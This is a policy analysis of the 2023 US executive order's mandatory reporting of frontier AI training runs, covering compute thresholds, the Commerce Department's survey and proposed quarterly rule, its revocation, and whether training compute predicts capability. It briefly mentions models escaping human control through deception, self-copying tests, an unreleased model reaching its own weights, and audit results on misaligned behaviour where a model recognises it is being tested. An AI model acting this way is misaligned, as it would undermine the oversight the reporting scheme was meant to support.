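# What government loses by giving up mandatory reporting of frontier training runs

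## What the reporting rule asked for, and how it ended

From January 2024 to January 2025, the United States government required AI companies to report their largest training runs, including runs that had not yet begun. The requirement came from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Governments still learn about frontier models through sources such as chip sales, cloud companies, published documents, voluntary tests, intelligence work, and the laws of some US states and the European Union. It is unclear how much of the missing information these sources can supply.

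### Training runs and how to measure them

A frontier model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds to an input. During a training run, computers feed the model huge amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, adjust the weights further.

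The finished weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that running a single copy takes relatively little computing power, which makes it very hard to find the machines running a stolen or leaked model. Training is much harder to hide because it takes a computing cluster, a large set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one model together. Meta, for example, used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B.

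The usual measure of a training run is the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, that the chips perform. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the standard way to work it out from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak rate of each chip × share of the peak achieved × time

The third term is there because chips never run at full speed for long. They wait for data from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues estimate that chips reach 20 to 60 per cent of full speed for language models. *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to the methods behind its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

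The order set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters. An H100 peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so a cluster at the threshold holds about 100,000 of them. Elon Musk's company xAI built the first installation of that size, which opened in Memphis in July 2024. At peak speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of its peak, it would take about 29 days.

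Most developers trained for longer and could use fewer chips. Erben and colleagues give two to four months as the normal length of a run. Over four months, at the same 40 per cent utilisation, about 24,000 H100s would be enough to pass 10^26 operations. A company could therefore exceed the model threshold with a cluster a quarter of the size needed to meet the cluster threshold, which is one reason for having both.

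A developer can also estimate the total from the model's design by multiplying the number of weights in active use by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, within about 6 per cent of a more careful count and well under half the threshold. Either calculation can be done before the run starts, and the result will hold if the developer sticks to its plan. Without such advance estimates, developers would have found it hard to comply with a duty to report planned runs.

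### What section 4.2(a) required

Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports. The main requirement applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse to help with a weapon.

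A company cannot easily apply that test to a model that does not exist yet. A count of operations avoids this problem, though it is an imperfect guide to danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform that many operations in about three days. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of one model that appeared to exceed the biological threshold and no public model that had reached 10^26.

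The companies had to keep the government informed, on a continuing basis, about the following:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find a model's flaws, and the steps the company had taken to make the model safer;
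- other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks of concern to national security.

Only the first three items are in the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of the scheme, added the last one in a rule for quarterly reports proposed in the Federal Register (2024), but presented it as part of the order's mandate. The addition matters because it is the only item broad enough to cover events the drafters did not foresee.

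The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. But section 4.2(a) did not require anyone to run those tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had no results to report. The section also gave officials no power to delay or stop a training run.

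Separately, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. Until Commerce decided otherwise, a large cluster meant machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The duty applied whether or not the owner planned to train a model. The order did not specify which number format to use when counting operations. An H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so an owner could put the threshold at 100,000 chips using 16-bit or 50,000 using 8-bit.

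### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president "an array of authorities to shape national defense preparedness programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Presidents have mostly used it to get things made. Both Trump and Biden invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Trump has since used it to increase the production of minerals and energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The act also lets the president gather information by demanding reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The same part of the act bars the government from publishing what companies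 hand over unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. BIS held the information-gathering power by delegation and had long used it to survey industry. It sent AI developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024.

Critics thought that this stretched the act too far. A policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the DPA for tangible crises of supply and production, and that Biden lacked the authority to regulate AI with it. The wording of the act seems to favour the government on the narrow matter of collecting information. The link to national defence is easier to challenge, because the act defines national defence by a list that includes military and energy production, homeland security and space, and most chatbot users are doing nothing of the kind. BIS replied, in effect, that makers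 of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already relied on AI models and would come to rely on frontier models too.

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, and a bill in the House of Representatives proposed extending the act for a further five years. The government could bring back the reports under the DPA only while the act is in force.

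### Why officials wanted notice before release

Sastry and colleagues write that before the order, only the companies knew the details of their frontier training runs, and the US government typically learned of a new model after the public announcement. They give no cases or figures, but several of them worked at OpenAI and were in a good position to know what a leading developer told officials.

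By the time a company announces a model, someone may already have stolen its weights. The company may also have been using the model internally for some time, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that certain dangers could be worse at that stage than after release, since a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and even to its own weights. Once copies have spread, finding them all is nearly impossible. A large training run, by contrast, occupies an expensive and conspicuous cluster for weeks or months, so a government can observe it while there is still time to prepare.

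BIS explained its needs in terms of defence supply, as the DPA more or less required. It wanted to know how many companies were building such models, so it could judge whether the government should encourage more of them. It wanted evidence that the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and secure enough that an enemy could not disable or manipulate them. It also wanted warning of dangerous capabilities that foreign adversaries or terrorists might exploit. Only this last need closely resembles the public case for the order, which was about safety.

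A government office that holds every leading developer's training plans is an obvious target for spies, as Sastry and colleagues warned. Staff who move between that office and rival companies could also take secrets with them. BIS accepted that the reported information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The AI order was the fifty-ninth of 78 orders and memoranda it revoked, on matters as different as immigration and Arctic drilling. The reasons given at the start of the document concern diversity programmes, border policy, climate regulation and burdens on business in general, and do not mention AI.

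Three days later, the White House gave reasons specific to AI in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It described Biden's order as "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and argued that the order's burdens would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. The fact sheet accompanied a new order, number 14179, and credited it with revoking Biden's order, which had already been revoked. The new order added a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, directed officials to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

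None of these documents mentions the training reports, so it is hard to tell how far the complaint about burdens was aimed at them. The paperwork burden was light for an industry of very large companies. BIS expected its quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. Having to entrust trade secrets to a government office may have been a greater burden, but the White House did not make that argument.

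Trump's action removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the DPA. Executive Order 13603, the older order that delegates the act's powers to the Commerce Department, is not among the 78 he revoked. Ending the reports was therefore a policy choice, and a president could reverse it without new legislation as long as the act remains in force. So far the administration has taken a different approach, with a June 2026 order that expands voluntary oversight of frontier models but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

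The timing makes the scheme hard to judge by its results. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation.

### Seven questions

A government that wants to keep up with frontier AI needs answers to seven questions. Section 4.2(a) covered some of them much better than others.

1. Who is training a frontier model? The order covered this directly, and it included companies that merely intended to train one.
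2. On what hardware, and at what scale? Cluster owners had to give the location and total computing power of each cluster, and the threshold of 10^26 operations set a minimum size for the runs themselves.
3. When will the model be ready? Companies had to report planned training, but the order did not ask for a completion or release date.
4. How does the developer protect the weights? The order was at its most explicit here, asking about both physical security and cybersecurity.
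5. What can the model do? The government would receive red-team results, to the extent that the company had run the tests.
6. Is the model in use inside the company before release? The order did not ask. Its duties applied whether or not a company ever released the model, so officials would at least have known that an unreleased model existed.
7. What has gone wrong? The order did not ask for reports of thefts, accidents or misuse. BIS could perhaps have asked about them under the catch-all item in its proposed rule.

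## What the government collected while the rule stood

When Trump revoked the order, the government held companies' answers to a single survey. As far as the public record shows, officials used the Defense Production Act to question companies about frontier models only that once. BIS had proposed permanent quarterly reporting, but the proposal had not taken effect, so most of what the government lost was reports that BIS had planned to collect.

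### The January 2024 survey

The survey went out on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Stanford University event that the administration was preparing to use the DPA in this way. According to the law firm Akin Gump's note *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), technology companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a significant amount of computing power, and about their safety tests.

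The following Monday, the White House announced that it had used the DPA to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", as Fox News reported. Companies had had the survey for only a weekend, so the announcement is very unlikely to have referred to their answers.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, said the aim was "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could not achieve that by itself. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Two companies could therefore test for the same danger in different ways and send results that officials had no good way to compare.

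BIS later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in the press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). As one would expect of a pilot, it went only to recipients BIS chose, described as "select companies" in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Officials could therefore use the survey to learn more about developers they already knew of, but not to find new ones.

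The survey also covered only one point in time. The order called for ongoing reporting, but BIS has not described a second round, and its September proposal would have had companies report any changes since the survey. By January 2025, BIS's newest answers may have been almost a year old. A frontier training run normally lasts two to four months, so a company could have planned, started and finished more than one in that time.

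### What officials disclosed about the answers

The White House fact sheet *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (October 2024) stated that developers had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) repeats this statement word for word, so the two documents count as one piece of evidence.

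Neither document names a company, says how many replied, or describes what they reported. Neither mentions the protection of model weights, which the order had covered in detail. That omission probably means little, because BIS wrote in the Federal Register that the survey had collected information responsive to section 4.2(a) as a whole. The public cannot tell whether any company refused to answer or how complete the answers were. The leading American developers were the obvious recipients, but no official has confirmed that any particular one replied.

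Officials also said little about what they had learned. When BIS announced its proposed rule in September 2024, more than seven months after the survey, three senior officials commented on it. All three talked about what future reports would do, and none mentioned a finding from the survey. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said the reports would help officials understand "the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

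Outsiders cannot tell whether the survey changed government policy or hardly anyone read it, partly because the DPA bans publishing what companies submit. So few companies were involved that even the total number of planned runs could have revealed one company's plans.

It is also unclear who read the survey answers. BIS ran the survey as part of a general programme of industry studies, which it carries out at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Those bodies would have been natural readers, as would the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that had begun to test new models by agreement with two developers, because companies' own red-team results are directly relevant to such testing. No public document shows whether BIS passed the answers to any of them.

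No one in government has said what happened to the answers after January 2025, either. No public account of the review that Trump's replacement order started covers the survey. BIS may well still have the files. Their main value now is historical, because a plan reported in January 2024 reveals very little about the models companies are training in December 2026.

### How the quarterly reports would have worked

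BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. The rule would have worked as follows.

1. By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January each year, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or plans to do either within the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions about its training activities, its model weights, its red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. The company has 30 calendar days to answer.
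3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which then has 14 days to send a corrected version. This repeats until BIS has a complete set.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond and can ask for more time.
5. A company that has reported once and then has nothing further to report must still confirm this every quarter. After seven such quarters in a row it can stop, until it again has something to report.

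The last step would have kept a company in regular contact with BIS for 21 months after its last reportable activity. A short email was enough, so this would have taken the company very little effort, and BIS would have known to ask why if the company stopped writing.

A developer that planned in early April to start a large run in September would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions promptly, the first answers would have arrived by about mid-May, more than three months before the run began. An announcement of the finished model could not have given the government that much time to prepare.

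The reporting schedule also left a gap. A developer that decided on 16 April to start a two-month run on 1 May would have finished it by the end of June. Its next notice was not due until 15 July, and BIS might not have received details until the middle of August. Few companies could organise their largest run so quickly, because they would first need to secure the chips, but a company that already had a suitable cluster could. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, raised a related problem in its comment on the rule, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It wrote that important developments could occur within days, between one report and the next.

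BIS tightened some of the order's technical definitions. When a chip multiplied two numbers and added a third in one step, the rule counted two operations, in line with industry practice. It measured a cluster's speed without the gains some chips make by skipping zeros, which manufacturers tend to include in advertised figures. It raised the minimum link speed between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, a change that might have brought in clusters spread over neighbouring buildings.

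The rule left other definitions loose. The order had counted all the operations used to train a model, while the rule referred to "any AI model training run" above 10^26. BIS defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning, but did not say whether a company should add those stages to the original run. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run and 4 × 10^25 in a later one would have passed the order's threshold, but could have argued that neither run passed the rule's. The rule also did not specify a number format, so the size of a reportable cluster could still vary by a factor of two.

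The quarterly system did not cover models trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS said it would cover them in a separate survey, using the order's lower threshold for such models. It is not publicly known whether BIS ever sent that survey.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). If BIS had finished it by the end of the year, the first notices could have arrived on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. There is no public sign that BIS completed the rule or formally withdrew it.

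### How many companies, and how much work

When BIS published the rule, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The lower limit of zero is strange, because BIS had surveyed the industry earlier that year, and xAI's Memphis installation, which was roughly at the cluster threshold, had opened two months before the rule was published. BIS may have been protecting what companies had told it, or its survey may have been out of date.

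BIS also wrote that the threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It cited a public tracking exercise that Epoch AI had published in April 2024, not the survey. The only information BIS gave the public about how many models exceeded the threshold therefore came from outside researchers.

The government gave up the reports at almost exactly the time when they would have begun to matter. Even if almost no existing model was over the threshold, the rule also covered planned runs, and the largest runs were growing. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025. Given the normal length of a run, xAI must have been training it by 15 October 2024, or planning to start within six months. Had the rule been in force by then, xAI would have had to report the run about four months before the model's release.

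BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two weeks' work for one person every quarter. Split among five, it is 1,000 hours each. BIS expected the number of companies to rise as the technology advanced, and noted that the Commerce Department could limit the increase by updating the thresholds.

### What the scheme could and could not tell officials

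The quarterly system would have been better than the survey at identifying who was training a frontier model, because companies would have had to come forward whether or not BIS already knew of them. The duty covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, so an American developer could not have escaped it by training abroad.

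Foreign developers training in their own countries did not have to report, so the scheme would not have helped the government track Chinese companies. If a foreign developer rented an American cluster, the owner would have had to report the cluster, but not what its customer was training on it.

Officials would have known the location and computing power of each large cluster, but not necessarily which company was using it. The Future of Life Institute asked BIS to require developers to identify the hardware used for each run. It also asked for a national register of large collections of advanced chips, with sellers reporting big purchases. It suggested that the cluster threshold might be ten times too high, because a cluster a tenth of the size could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months.

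BIS did not propose to ask companies when a model would be ready. Its staff could have estimated when the main computation would end by dividing the planned number of operations by the cluster's realistic speed, if the company reported both. But companies may then spend weeks or months on further training and testing before the model is ready.

The scheme was strongest on security. Developers rarely have a commercial reason to publish how they protect their models, and doing so would help thieves, so a confidential report is a sensible way for a government to get this information. The weakness is that companies would have described their own defences, and the rule included no routine inspections, although the DPA would have allowed them.

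Self-reporting was a bigger problem when companies reported what a model can do. A company could choose which tests to run and summarise the results as it liked. The Future of Life Institute illustrated how a summary can mislead with a hypothetical test in which 100 biologists assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and find on average that it makes the task 10 per cent easier. Ten of them may have found that it makes the task 20 per cent easier, and another ten that it does not help at all. The high results matter more than the average for this kind of danger, because one successful attacker is enough. The institute therefore wanted BIS to collect the raw data, including results that testers had set aside as outliers, along with anonymous details of the testers' expertise and financial ties.

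The rule contained no question about internal use. A company could report a training run, finish it, and use the model for its own software and research without having to tell BIS. BIS could have asked about internal use under the rule's catch-all item, but it would have had to think of the question itself.

Companies could also have delayed reporting accidents and surprises. If a company had discovered in late April that a model had an unexpected and dangerous ability, it could have waited until July to report it. The Future of Life Institute proposed a one-week deadline for such discoveries, and a confidential channel for employees to contact BIS directly if their employer left something out or described it misleadingly. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, proposed a similar channel in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, but would have opened it to outsiders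 too. The channel seems the most valuable of the proposed additions, because it would have let officials check a company's account without inspecting the company. BIS never publicly replied to any of these ideas, because agencies normally answer comments when they issue the final rule and BIS never issued one.

The penalties for failing to comply were light: a fine of up to $10,000 for a company, or up to a year in prison for an individual, according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford 100,000 AI chips. The threat of prison, and the embarrassment of being caught hiding a training run from the government, would presumably have mattered more.

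### The objections and the replies

Critics such as the Mercatus Center argued that the DPA was the wrong law for requiring these reports. In the proposed rule, BIS explained why it relied on the act. The act covers American industry's ability to support the national defence, and its text links that ability to industry's international competitiveness. BIS reasoned that because other countries were building frontier models into their weapons and intelligence systems, American manufacturers would have to do the same to remain competitive.

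That argument works better for the January survey than for the quarterly system. The survey resembled many others that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had carried out. In its more usual surveys, BIS assures companies that it will use their forecasts only for aggregate statistics and that their answers will not affect their chances of government funding. The quarterly AI reports would have continued indefinitely, and BIS wanted them partly to judge which individual models were secure enough for defence work. This is closer to supervising companies than to studying an industry. Mayer Brown expected the reports to influence later regulation, perhaps including new licensing controls. The act's wording is probably broad enough to allow the quarterly system anyway, but the revocation left the question open.

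Some in industry accepted BIS's role. SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies in software, data and publishing, acknowledged in its comment that BIS had a critical role in national security and that the bureau's expertise was an important reason for giving it this task.

A more general complaint about the DPA comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have kept widening the idea of national defence, turning the act into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. Grabow mainly objects to subsidies for favoured industries, which are a much greater intervention than a demand for information. But BIS relied on the same wide idea of national defence, so a stricter definition could have undermined the reports too.

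By BIS's figures, a typical company would spend a few hundred hours a year on reporting, so the complaint about burden is hard to sustain. A stronger form of the complaint is about which companies would have to report. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds to decide this. If the threshold covers the wrong models, even a small amount of paperwork is wasted.

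The most serious objection is that collecting trade secrets in one place is dangerous, and BIS had only partly answered it. The DPA's confidentiality clause stops officials from publishing the information, but not a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. The rule had companies send their first notices to an ordinary government email address. BIS would have told them later how to submit the detailed answers, and was still asking the public how to store them. The Future of Life Institute's proposed additions would have made the problem worse, since an attacker would want raw results from biological weapons tests. Detailed reports need very secure storage, and BIS had not yet shown that it had any.

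### The Defense Production Act after the revocation

The revocation left the DPA's information power intact, and BIS still cited it in 2026 to require answers to its surveys of other industries.

However, keeping the act in force has become a recurring problem. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not renew it until November. The Congressional Research Service does not list the power to collect information among the act's few permanent provisions. So for several weeks, the government would have had no authority under the act to demand training reports, even if the president had wanted them.

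Congress has since extended the act in short steps, first to January 2026, then to September 2026, and most recently to 11 December 2026. The latest extension, whose text appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), is part of a stopgap funding law. Both houses passed the law by large majorities, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Another lapse is possible but would probably be brief, since Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950.

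The five-year renewal bill in the House would leave the government's power to collect information largely as it is. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would stop the government from using the act to obtain sensitive personal data and raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000. It would raise the fine for breaching confidentiality by the same amount. It would also limit the president's separate power to put government orders ahead of other customers', allowing its use only in declared emergencies and disasters. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, so neither party's members on the committee seem to have seen the AI survey as a reason to take away the information power.

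## What a training-compute figure reveals about a model

A president who revived the training reports would first have to decide which runs they should cover. The 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule with the old threshold would not have required Anthropic to report those training runs.

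### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argued that training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, was the best first filter available for picking out models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their argument starts from scaling laws. Researchers trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss can usually do more. A more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on it, so its failures do more harm.

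Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. Its advantages as a measure are mostly practical. A developer can estimate the figure before the run begins, and a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, so evasion brings little benefit. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies.

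Most alternatives to a training-compute figure come too late. Testing what a model can do gives a better idea of its risks, but requires a model to test. The number of users is unknown before release. Officials could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts the compute figure for the quality of the training methods, but that quality is much harder to measure than compute.

Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to determine which companies must notify the government and examine their models more closely, but not to determine on their own which safety measures a model needs. Section 4.2(a) was close to this idea, since it required companies to report information and gave officials no power to stop anything. Setting the threshold too low in such a rule is a fairly minor mistake, because a company with a harmless model only has to fill in some forms. If the threshold is too high, officials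 may hear nothing about a dangerous model until its developer announces it.

### What the count leaves out

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. According to the news story *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, they accepted compute as an inexpensive first screen. They objected to relying on it alone, because training needs keep changing and the figure doesn't reflect how people use a model.

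Both groups of researchers therefore supported using compute as a first filter, but differed mainly in how long they expected it to keep working. Heim and Koessler thought that more efficient training might only gradually weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk.

The later stages of training changed faster than that. When Heim and Koessler wrote, these stages usually took about 1 per cent as many operations as the main run, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. They advised regulators to count only the main run, even though they cited estimates that later improvements could help a model as much as five to 20 times more compute would. Developers then began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

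Kaplan's article lets readers compare loss, which reflects only the main run, with a score on Anthropic's in-house capability index, which combines many tests. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gave the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. A later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

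A limit on loss could therefore have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, which is more capable. A count of operations in the main run has the same weakness because it also ignores the later stages of training. The 2023 order avoided part of the problem by counting those stages, though BIS's proposed rule was less clear about them.

Even a complete count of training operations leaves out the computing a model does when it answers. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems when given longer to work on them, but its training figure stays the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that test scores often depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed when it answers. Two customers using identical weights may therefore in effect have models of different ability if one allows more computing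 than the other.

The link between compute and harm is weaker still. The order's drafters acknowledged this when they set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score, 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, 2.67. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A large model that misbehaves less often may still do more damage when it does, or when someone misuses it.

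### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan's article was mainly about whether loss was the right measure for such limits, but it also reported that many of the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were well under that figure, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

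The figures include reinforcement learning and other later stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Anthropic. If the figures covered only the main run, a model with a low figure could still have had a great deal of later training.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have exceeded 10^26. Nesov also lowered an earlier estimate for the smaller Opus 4 models from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000.

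Such errors affect arguments about the law. Since June 2026, Anthropic has wanted to lower the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to ifeng, and the new figures support its case. On 30 November, David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that this threshold would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. Leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's article showed that the 10^27 figure was at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models. The figure may still be right for other developers, since Kaplan covered only Anthropic.

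Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years. As AI makes research more productive, Kaplan thinks, a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. A company that wanted to evade a regulator relying on the old threshold could therefore stay below it by training efficiently, without hiding anything.

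Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of computing power. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use it for experiments and for generating synthetic data, which is training material written by other models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the effect of experiments:

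rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the computing for research while labour stays the same makes progress about 37 per cent faster, since 2^0.45 is 1.37. The exponents are rough guesses, but if they are close to correct, a company's total computing power is a better guide to how fast its models will improve than the size of its largest run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. That is enough for a dozen runs just under the threshold, or for one such run and many experiments.

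The 2023 order did not require companies to report how they divide their computing between different uses. Anthropic has started to publish some information about this, including a snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026).

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six every year. They first had to put old and new models on one scale, which is difficult because few models have taken all the same tests. They assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D. A model's expected score is 50 per cent when C equals D and rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65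 for GPT-5.

They then related capability to the number of training operations, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training methods. The two are hard to tell apart because developers usually improve their methods and enlarge their runs at the same time. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for three families, each with four models from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168.

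With k fixed, b can be calculated for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. This corresponds to a yearly reduction in compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, reported as six.

By the same numbers, the most capable models have recently gained about 0.55 points a year in total, a little over half of it from better methods and the rest from larger runs. Another outside guess, in the essay *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms contribute perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated is compatible with both.

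If methods become six times more efficient each year, they become 216 times more efficient in three years. A result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would then take about 4.6 × 10^23 in October 2026. A developer with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak could finish that in 13 days, while the original run would have taken the same chips about eight years.

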